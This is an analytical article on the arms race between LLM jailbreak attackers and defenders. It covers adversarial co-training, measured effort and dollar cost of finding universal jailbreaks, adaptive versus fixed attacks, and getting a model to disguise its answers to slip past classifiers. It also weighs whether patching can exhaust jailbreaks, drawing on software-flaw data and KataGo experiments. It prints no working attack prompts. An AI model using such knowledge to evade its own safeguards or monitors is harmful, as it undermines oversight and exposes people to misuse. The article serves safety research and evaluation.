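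In these proofs, "safe" means only that the judge gives the answer an acceptable score, and a model could meet that standard by refusing every request. Both research teams also acknowledge that real training may never reach an exact equilibrium.

MAGIC's attacker improved at first and then struggled to find better attacks. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the contest approaching equilibrium, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker had simply stopped discovering new kinds of attack. Their test with a different attacker, which planned its approach over several messages, makes the second explanation more plausible. Although the defender had become much better at resisting the attacker it trained against, this new attacker still jailbroke it on 85.4% of harmful requests when given ten strategies for each, compared with 94.9% for the original model.

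### Why attackers narrow

A defender can learn only from the attacks it encounters. If the attacker keeps using one approach, the defender may become very good at resisting it but remain weak against others.

Liu and colleagues found that a changing opponent helped keep the attacker from relying on one tactic. When they trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 when only the attacker was trained and 4.6 in self-play.

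A changing opponent is not always enough, though. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a single learning defender in three separate runs. To measure variety, Tava calculated how different the attacker's attempts at the same harmful request were in meaning, and compared the result with the attacker before training:

Diversity retained = average difference after training / average difference before training

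A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the values were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate on first attempts against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety rose early in two of the runs before falling, so a shorter experiment might have led to the opposite conclusion.

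*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares attackers trained against a defender that also learns with attackers trained against a fixed one. Near the end of training, 83–88% of attacks shared a common opening when the defender was learning, and 80–92% did when it was fixed. The learning defender made little difference, probably because it learned too little. Its updates were small, and 57–65% of the training attacks were still succeeding near the end, so the attacker was under little pressure to change.

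Defenders can also forget how to resist old attacks, which would allow cycling. *DACE* (2026) tries to address both problems. It sorts attacks into |B| categories and measures their variety as H/log |B|, where H is the entropy of the attacks' distribution across categories. This is 1 if all the categories are equally common and 0 if every attack falls into one. The attacker earns extra reward for variety, and the defender keeps training on old attacks. Wang and colleagues deal with forgetting more simply, by retraining the original defender on the collected attacks each time instead of training the latest version further. ACE-Safety revisits attacks that still work after a round of training.

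### How public use differs

In co-training, every attempt gets a score, and both sides learn from it. The developer of a public model, however, sees only the attacks it detects or someone reports. People may also disagree about whether an answer was harmful, as Anthropic and the US government did over Fable 5.

Even a clear score can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous rules or quirks in the grading. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, about 40% of its rewrites no longer matched the intent of the original request, so some of its successes came from changing what was being asked. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes unreliable over time. This may improve training, but if the judge's standards change, success rates from different rounds are harder to compare.

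The attacker in a training run is also limited to the attacks its training setup allows, while people outside are not. GPT-Red could have a defender read malicious text, but it couldn't combine such text with flaws in the surrounding software, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. Although GPT-Red beat people in the contest, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or attack classes it misses.

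In co-training, one team normally owns both models, so it can choose how quickly each learns, save every version and ensure that neither holds anything back. Its attacker can fail thousands of times without being banned. A public attacker may get fewer attempts, but can keep a successful jailbreak secret until a better model comes out. GPT-Red's training has no equivalent of this choice to withhold a jailbreak.

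*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a platform where attackers and defenders from different teams can compete without sharing their models. One of its tests also shows how easily a defence can get credit for attacks it didn't stop. A deliberately minimal defence was placed in front of a model, and no attack succeeded in 30 rounds, but the defence had blocked nothing because the model refused every request by itself. Similarly, when an old jailbreak stops working on a public model after a patch, the patch may not be the reason.

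The attackers in these experiments look for new ways to achieve goals researchers set. OpenAI can turn the everyday tasks it uses to train its models into new settings for attacks, so GPT-Red's training can expand as the company's products do. But OpenAI still decides what counts as a successful attack, and a criminal may think of a use for one of its models that nobody at the company has considered.

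## Have attacks on deployed models escalated?

"Jailbreaks are escalating" can mean that they take more effort to find, that they have become more complex, that they exploit new weaknesses, or that software now finds attacks people once had to think up themselves. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a safeguard can become harder to beat while attackers learn nothing new, and a program can try old tricks much faster than a person without improving on any of them.

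The public evidence is fairly strong that the best-defended systems take experts much more effort to jailbreak than systems did a few years ago, and that professional testers now use software for much of their search for jailbreaks. Experts also seem to have found some new classes of attack. There is little sign that ordinary users' attacks have become more complex, but the best data on those users come from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era.

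### Effort

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

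Two systems can't show a trend, and biological misuse is among the domains that developers defend most heavily. The comparison also leaves out the time spent discovering the public attack, which may have been days. The institute's expert could reuse that attack on the earlier system but had to develop a new one for the later system. If somebody had then posted the new jailbreak online, the next person might have needed only 10 minutes again. Part of the 40-fold difference is therefore the difference between copying a jailbreak and inventing one. That difference still matters to a developer, because far more people can copy a jailbreak than invent one, and the institute expects that a novice would need much longer than 7 hours.

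Davies, whose team did the testing, called time a "pretty rough metric". He said that every time defenders had made progress over the previous two years, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. If his testers were getting better, a system that took them 7 hours in 2025 was probably harder to jailbreak than one that would have taken them 7 hours in 2023. His account is also direct evidence that at least one group of attackers adapts to new defences. But the institute pays its testers to keep going, while a criminal might give up or try a different model.

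The institute attributes the extra effort attackers need mostly to developers' work on safeguards, including additional classifiers, better safety training and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. Smarter models alone don't seem to explain it. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

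According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute later developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Because this figure is for cybersecurity and the earlier seven-hour figure is for biology, we can't tell from them whether jailbreaking has become easier or harder since 2025. But experts could still jailbreak a leading model within a working day in 2026.

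### The price of recombining known techniques

Few groups can spend days of expert time on every new model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tried to measure effort in dollars instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

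They tested these combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber harms. If a combination worked on at least half of eight requests in one domain, they tested it on 24 new requests. If it worked on at least half of those too, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

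| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Each of the first two costs is the amount FAR.AI spent querying the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

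An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and has to make sure it is reliable. Many of the jailbreaks may also be minor variations on the same idea, so 63 successes do not amount to 63 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which works roughly like this:

cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

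The attacker in this estimate screens each combination with 8 queries, then uses 95 more to confirm each promising one, for a total of 103. If a share s of combinations passes the screen, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 95s queries per combination. For example, if 5% pass, the average is about 13 queries instead of 103.

The price depends heavily on the method. For cyber harms on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24. The second estimate is $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the screening. But the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

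The announcement overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5. In the technical report, a jailbreak counted if it worked in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because there were no successes to divide the total cost by. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The researchers could therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, and someone searching at random would expect to try at least 330 before finding one. The limit is $14,200 wherever the test found no successes, including biology on Grok 4.5, because it depends on how many combinations were tested.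 It is not a measured cost for Fable 5 or Sol.

These prices cover only the queries of an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, not the attacker's time or the risk of an account ban. On the other hand, the test excluded adaptive attacks, which often do best against strong safeguards, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Its automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample. Nobody checked whether the models' answers were accurate.

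FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added safeguards that the version released in June lacked. Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations, but someone found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

The effort needed therefore depends on whether the attacker needs a particular model. Recombining known techniques would not have been enough to jailbreak Fable 5 or Sol, but an attacker willing to use any leading model could still have succeeded, at least outside biology, with old techniques, the right software and a few hundred dollars.

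### Complexity

A jailbreak can be complex in its wording or in the process that produces it. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied wording in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including everyday chats, conversations people had chosen to share, and red teaming at two DEF CON hacker conventions. For the main analysis, they scored a sample of about 104,000 on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary variety, readability and how predictable the text was to a language model.

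Jailbreaks turned out to be hardly more complex than other conversations. The researchers compared groups using Cliff's delta, which imagines drawing one conversation at random from each group:

δ = chance that the first scores higher − chance that the second scores higher

A value of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 means the first group always scores higher. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks scored 0.20 against normal conversations, meaning the jailbreak would be longer in about 60% of random pairs.

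Only one collection, WildChat, had enough dated conversations to show a trend. The complexity of users' messages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed about the same. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to the models. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that the evidence contradicts the idea of an escalating arms race.

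Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, mainly because of how they defined a jailbreak. They used an automated tool to score each conversation for toxicity, and counted it as an attempted jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5 and as a successful one if the model's side did too. By this definition, a story in which two characters insult each other could count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for help with a dangerous pathogen probably would not, even if it used an ingenious technique. Some of the most sophisticated attacks may therefore have been grouped with the normal conversations, which would make the two groups look more alike. The measures could also miss a clever attack written in plain language, since a short, simple prompt can exploit an obscure weakness.

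It seems safe to conclude, more narrowly, that most people who got toxic text out of a chatbot did not write anything elaborate, and did not start doing so when the models improved. People who shared jailbreaks on forums in 2023 may have behaved differently, since their prompts were longest in months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Of the collections Creo and colleagues compared, the two from the DEF CON events differed most from each other. Specialists may change their methods faster than ordinary users, or the events may have set different tasks.

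The process behind an attack matters more on recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), published in June, tested the two models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. An extended version, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and a stricter panel of five AI judges, at least four of which had to agree that an answer was harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

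| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated revision after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% (incomplete test) | Not tested |
| Search through many possible revisions | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Fixed disguises, including many of the tricks that worked in 2023, had nearly stopped working. Almost 47,000 attempts on each model produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Attacks revised in response to the model accounted for 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5. Franco's figures of 94% and 97% are higher because they include the persuasive rewordings, which do not adapt to the model.

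Adaptive attacks can be short. About half of the successes against Fable 5 in the search through many revisions came at the first step. These were one-off jailbreaks for a wide range of harms, many of them less heavily defended against than biological weapons, so the result is consistent with experts needing hours to find a universal jailbreak.

The absolute rates are uncertain. The June version used a majority vote of three judges and put the strongest attack's success rate on Opus 4.8 at about 11%, compared with 8.5% under the stricter panel. No one has checked a large sample of the judgments by hand. Franco also did not model the output filters and monitoring that ordinary products may add to these models.

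The decline of fixed disguises shows that safeguards have changed which attacks work, but attackers haven't necessarily become more inventive. Researchers had published all four kinds of attack before any of these models came out, so someone who switches from a fixed disguise to a more complex adaptive attack may have downloaded it.

### New classes of attack

The institute's 7-hour jailbreak was new, but it may have exploited an old weakness, and the institute has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell. A better example of an attack that became useful because of a particular defence comes from red teamers testing Anthropic's classifiers, who got the model to disguise its answers. Disguising answers became much more useful once a classifier was reading them, just as ramps became useful in hide-and-seek once the hiders built forts. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also found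 a class of prompt injection that the company had not seen before.

Attackers often don't need to invent new techniques. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques rather than copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of well-known prompts. The adapted techniques still produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert's combinations of techniques succeeded far more often than random combinations, but mostly against the same weak points. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, both methods' success rates ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93).

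In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly jailbreaks changed in public use. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, drawing on two collections of shared jailbreaks and on harmless conversations from WildChat. They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

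A detector that retrained itself each week did much better. It labelled the new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, then trained on those labels as if they were correct. With both detectors set to flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, the updating one missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and the fixed one missed 4%. This method works only if attacks change gradually, because the detector has to recognise most of each week's jailbreaks to learn from them. Its success suggests that most new jailbreaks in 2023 resembled recent ones.

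Piet and colleagues built a second detector because an entirely new kind of attack could defeat this method. The second detector separates a suspected jailbreak from the user's request, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed about 4% of jailbreaks, more than the updating detector did, but caught some unfamiliar ones that the updating detector had missed.

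The study covers only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. Part of the timeline is simulated. For one source, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, the researchers sampled each day's prompts in proportion to their votes. A prompt could therefore become more common in the data because it was popular on the site, whether or not more people were using it. The attackers also weren't trying to get past these detectors, which did not exist yet. The results show that jailbreaks changed during 2023, but not that they changed in response to patches.

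New classes of attack have appeared mainly where skilled testers or automated attackers faced strong defences. The people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 seem more often to have made gradual changes to existing ones.

### From people to machines

Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their study because they were rarer than handwritten ones, cost more to run and required more expertise. Each of those reasons has since weakened, at least for professional testers.

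In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method that could find universal jailbreaks of even the leading classifiers. The attackers in Franco's study were open-weight models modified not to refuse, and they worked without a human expert. Developers now use automation on a much larger scale. The 700,000 GPU-hours reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) equal about 80 years on a single GPU.

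Human experience still helped in FAR.AI's test. Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 made up 77% of the combinations the expert chose, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But random search is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the results of failed attempts. In OpenAI's contest scenarios, GPT-Red, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts, did far better than people.

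It is much less clear how far malicious users have made the same shift. Developers can look for automated attacks in their logs, but outsiders mostly rely on what attackers choose to publish, which can be misleading. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined the examples behind Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and concluded that another system had produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but an outsider with only screenshots could not have checked which model produced the examples.

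Automation also helps developers as well as attackers. It makes each jailbreak attempt less work for anyone with the necessary software and computing power, and a developer can start searching for jailbreaks before the public has access to the model.

### Where time-shift data are missing

None of the four claims is backed by a complete time-shift test. Most of the available results come from testing old attacks on new models, where the attacks usually work less well. For example, 0DIN tests each new model against every jailbreak that has worked before, and fewer of them worked on each of the three Claude models for which it published counts.

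*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and ordered both by date. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave concrete and complete help with the original request. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family, which is consistent with improving defences. But larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak because they were better at following complicated prompts.

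Even a full table of published methods would be an imperfect record of how users and developers adapt to each other. Researchers may publish a method because it is new, whether or not a patch has blocked the previous one. Later methods might therefore work better because research has progressed, even if attackers are not responding to patches.

New versions of a model don't always resist old attacks better. Timm and colleagues ran the same combinations on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of those ten were on Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks.

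Results for new attacks on old defences are much harder to find. The test of the fixed detector from 2023 comes close, and it missed more of the later jailbreaks than the early ones. But Piet and colleagues had trained it on the earliest jailbreaks, which gave it an advantage on those. A detector trained only on December's jailbreaks might have missed just as many of February's. Without this reverse test, we can't tell whether jailbreaks had become harder to detect or merely different.

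The institute similarly did not report how the 7-hour jailbreak performed on the earlier system. Its success rate there might not have been very informative anyway, because the public attack already worked so well that a newer one had little room to do better.

Franco's results include a pattern that looks like cycling, where an old attack starts working again. One persuasive rewording succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was more willing to answer at all, which could have explained part of the increase. It answered 76% of the prompts in the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, compared with 56% for Fable 5. But when Franco counted only the prompts that each model had answered, persuasion still succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. The gap for the more elaborate search nearly closed, at 9.7% on Fable 5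 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1.

Anthropic may have weakened a defence while trying to make Fable 5.1 more useful. It had been reducing false alarms in biology and cybersecurity, but persuasion attacks improved most in other areas, such as economic crime and abusive speech. Franco also used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Using the newer model to attack Fable 5 as well would help to show whether the attacks had become stronger or the defence had become weaker, but Franco did not do this.

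## Can patching use up the supply of jailbreaks?

A successful patch leaves attackers with fewer ways past a safeguard. If there were only a few to begin with, a developer that kept patching would eventually run out of jailbreaks to fix, and the cycle would end. If there are millions, patching may stop particular attackers without making the next jailbreak any harder to find. Software-security researchers have debated the same question about flaws in programs for more than twenty years, with better data.

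### Twenty flaws or twenty thousand

Suppose an attacker has secretly found one flaw in a program, and the developer then finds and fixes ten flaws. For simplicity, suppose also that every flaw is equally easy to find. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | 20 flaws | 20,000 unrelated flaws | 20,000 flaws in 20 equal classes, where each fix removes a whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ten fixes remove the attacker's flaw | 50% | 0.05% | 50% |
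| Flaws left | 10 | 19,990 | 10,000 |
| Time needed to find another flaw | Twice as long | 0.05% longer | Twice as long |

With 20,000 unrelated flaws, the developer would have to fix 10,000 to have an even chance of removing the one the attacker had found. Patching could also fail when the supply is small, because an attacker who had found five of the 20 flaws would lose all five only about 1.6% of the time.

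The last column matters most for jailbreaks. The number of jailbreaks is practically unlimited if every wording counts as a separate one. But many of them exploit the same weaknesses, and the best patches in Peng and colleagues' experiment also stopped most variants of an attack. Whether patching can use up the supply therefore depends on both how many jailbreaks there are and how many each patch stops.

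### Old code gets safer, slowly

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that fixing flaws greatly reduced the number left. If it did, people should find fewer new flaws in a program as it ages. Rescorla checked four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in any.

Rescorla also pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs and fitted a model in which the rate of discovery falls exponentially. In this model, the chance that somebody finds a given flaw within a time t is:

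1 − e^(−t/θ)

The fitted value of θ was 48.6 months, which gives a chance of about 22% per year. Rescorla thought 22% was too high because pooling the data exaggerated the decline, and he could not rule out that there was no decline.

Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good, because many users install patches late or never, and attackers can learn from a published patch where to look. This reasoning applies less well to jailbreaks, because the developer of a hosted model can patch the model for everyone at once without announcing what they fixed. Rescorla acknowledged that fixing flaws privately might be worthwhile.

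In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered with more careful data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws through the source code to find when each had entered it. Of these, 87 were already there when the 7.5-year study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of all such flaws by the end.

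The decline was slow, as it took at least 2.6 years for half of the older flaws to be found. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline might reflect fading interest. But Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD until 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure over time, although newly written code was not necessarily safer.

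At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was the same at the end of Ozment and Schechter's study as at the beginning, so old fixes still counted. AI models lack this advantage. Developers release new ones every few months, and retraining can change how a model responds to any prompt, including one that an earlier patch had dealt with. For example, one of Franco's persuasion attacks worked much better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. A classifier's rules and training examples are probably the closest equivalent to OpenBSD's old code, because a developer can keep them when it replaces the model. If patching does use up jailbreaks anywhere, it is more likely to do so with classifiers.

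### When two people find the same flaw

How often people independently find the same flaw also indicates the size of the supply. Two teams that each found ten flaws at random would have about five in common if there were 20 flaws in total, and almost certainly none if there were 20,000.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon studied 207 exploits for previously unknown software flaws, which a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. These figures exclude flaws that others found but kept secret.

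Other researchers found more overlap. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examined 182 flaws that Microsoft had credited to outside finders between 2002 and 2004. At least two people had independently reported 7.7% of them before Microsoft released a patch, usually within a few months. Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017) estimated a rediscovery rate of 12.7% across more than 2,600 flaws, and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017.

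These rates are far higher than we would expect if the supply of flaws were huge and every flaw were equally hard to find. The supply could still be large, though. People may find the same flaws because those are easy to find, while thousands of harder ones remain. Ozment suggested other reasons for overlap, such as people using similar tools, or hearing about a new class of flaw and searching for examples of it at the same time.

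Jailbreakers are likely to find the same jailbreaks as each other, since many of them start from the same published techniques. OpenAI's GPT-Red and a separate research group discovered the same new class of prompt injection at about the same time. This overlap helps the developer, because the jailbreaks it finds are more likely than a random selection to include those an attacker finds. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws were to find in Firefox and Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome). It reports that finding and patching flaws made things harder for attackers.

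A company that runs a jailbreak bounty could calculate a rediscovery rate from the reports it receives. Outsiders usually can't, because the reports are confidential.

### Nine rounds of patching in Go

Go is an unusually favourable setting for testing whether repeated patching works, because the best programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the defender doesn't have to worry about refusing harmless requests. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, against a known weakness.

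Researchers had earlier trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo misjudged as safe from capture. The attacker was otherwise so weak that it lost to human amateurs, and people can easily learn to defend against the trick.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, which was to add examples of these positions to the program's training. The patched version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the patched version, using 8% as much computing as the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. They also trained an attacker that won 91% of its games with an unrelated trick. The developer added examples of the new attacks, but another ring attack still beat the next version in 56% of games.

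A static test would have given the first patch a perfect score, because it would have replayed only the attack the patch was designed to stop. Adaptive attacks have broken many published language model defences that had passed static tests.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues patched KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. The defenders soon won more than 95% of their games against the attacker they had just trained on. Later versions of each side also beat earlier versions of the other, which is the result expected from a time-shift test when both sides are escalating.

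But the ninth attacker could still beat the ninth defender in 90% of games. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never faced the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender had used. This attacker won 81% of its games.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type of neural network. A retrained version of the original attacker beat it in 78% of games, so KataGo's network design was not the cause of the weakness. They suspected self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. An autocurriculum can therefore produce superhuman players with a weakness that an amateur could exploit.

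Nearly all the reliable attacks in these experiments used some version of the ring trick. The differences between versions looked minor to people, but the program had to learn each one almost from scratch. In terms of the invented table, there may have been only a few classes of attack, but each patch removed only a small part of one. A developer could have the same problem with jailbreaks if its patches stop known variants without correcting the underlying weakness.

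Tseng and colleagues still thought that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, because learning to resist any fixed attack took little compute. This seems less likely for language models, which can receive almost any text. But a company can add classifiers and ban accounts, whereas the attackers in the Go experiments could practise against the defender without limit.

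### What theory rules out

Two mathematical results suggest that some jailbreaks will remain however long a developer keeps patching.

The first concerns the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part starts with a weight of α, which safety training can make very small. Text that is more typical of the ill-behaved part shifts weight towards it, much as evidence changes the odds between two explanations. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of the following length, measured in sentences, can make the model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part:

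length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Here β is the minimum average amount of evidence per sentence, and ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to that of the ill-behaved part.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of 1/α, making bad behaviour much rarer helps little. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of about one in 500 million. With β at 10 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives a length of 2.6 sentences. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would add 0.7 of a sentence.

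The proof assumes that the model divides into two such parts, that they differ enough for each sentence to provide evidence, and that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt. It doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero. It also covers only the model, not any classifiers around it. Wolf and colleagues tested behaviours such as expressing anti-immigration views, using specially trained models as stand-ins for the ill-behaved part. It is easier to score whether a model expresses an opinion than whether it gives accurate instructions for a dangerous task, and the theorem doesn't show that a model knows how to do such a task.

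The other result concerns filters, including classifiers that check a user's prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that are quick to seal but take a certain amount of computing to open. They show how to construct a model that can open a harmful request sealed this way. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the sealed request from an innocent prompt.

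This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a harmful one among them, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that such models are possible, but they do not show that any commercial model is one.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model does. That result involves answers whose harmfulness is hard to determine, such as a complex business plan with hidden consequences. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in plainly written instructions for making a weapon. Both results largely do not apply to Anthropic's probe, because it reads numbers from inside the model.

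Neither result shows how much effort it would take to jailbreak a commercial system. Wolf and colleagues give the length of a prompt that would work, but not how many failed attempts it would take to find one against a model with classifiers and monitoring. Ball and colleagues don't estimate how many requests could get past the filters on an ordinary model. Under their assumptions, these proofs mean that the supply of jailbreaks may never reach zero, but they are consistent with a supply of either 20 or 20,000.

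### Making the remaining jailbreaks expensive

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't need to remove every jailbreak. Safeguards can still prevent misuse if most attackers find jailbreaks too expensive, too slow or too likely to be detected.

Account bans show how this could work. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of finding a working jailbreak, and each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is:

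p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and d is 1 in 50 (both invented), an account has about a 5% chance of success, and an attacker would need 21 accounts on average. If the developer patched 90% of the jailbreaks, p would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the attacker would need about 201 accounts. The developer could get the same effect without patching anything by detecting failures ten times as often. A developer facing a very large supply of jailbreaks might therefore benefit more from improving its monitoring than from patching them one at a time.

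The formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, which makes the developer's position look better than it is. The larger problem is that only the person who finds a jailbreak has to go through all the failed attempts. Anyone who copies a public jailbreak, buys one or has been saving one for a better model can avoid most of them. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also varies widely between companies' models, as FAR.AI's tests showed.

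The Go experiments offer a more direct test, because Tseng and colleagues recorded how much computation each side used. The table shows the results of training a new attacker against KataGo after nine rounds of patching. The defender's search is the number of times it examines possible continuations before each move.

| Defender's search per move | Result for the new attacker |
|---|---|
| 256 | Won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training |
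| 1,024 | Needed slightly more than four times as much computing |
| 4,096 | Won only 4% of games after about 1,400 GPU-days, and stopped improving |

At the lowest setting, the attacker learned to beat the program after nine rounds of patching sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unpatched program. When the defender searched four times as much, the attacker's compute use rose about as fast as the defender's. At 4,096, patching had made a real difference, since the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the unpatched program at that setting. But the ninth attacker from the main experiment still won 42% of its games when the defender searched 16 times as much as that.

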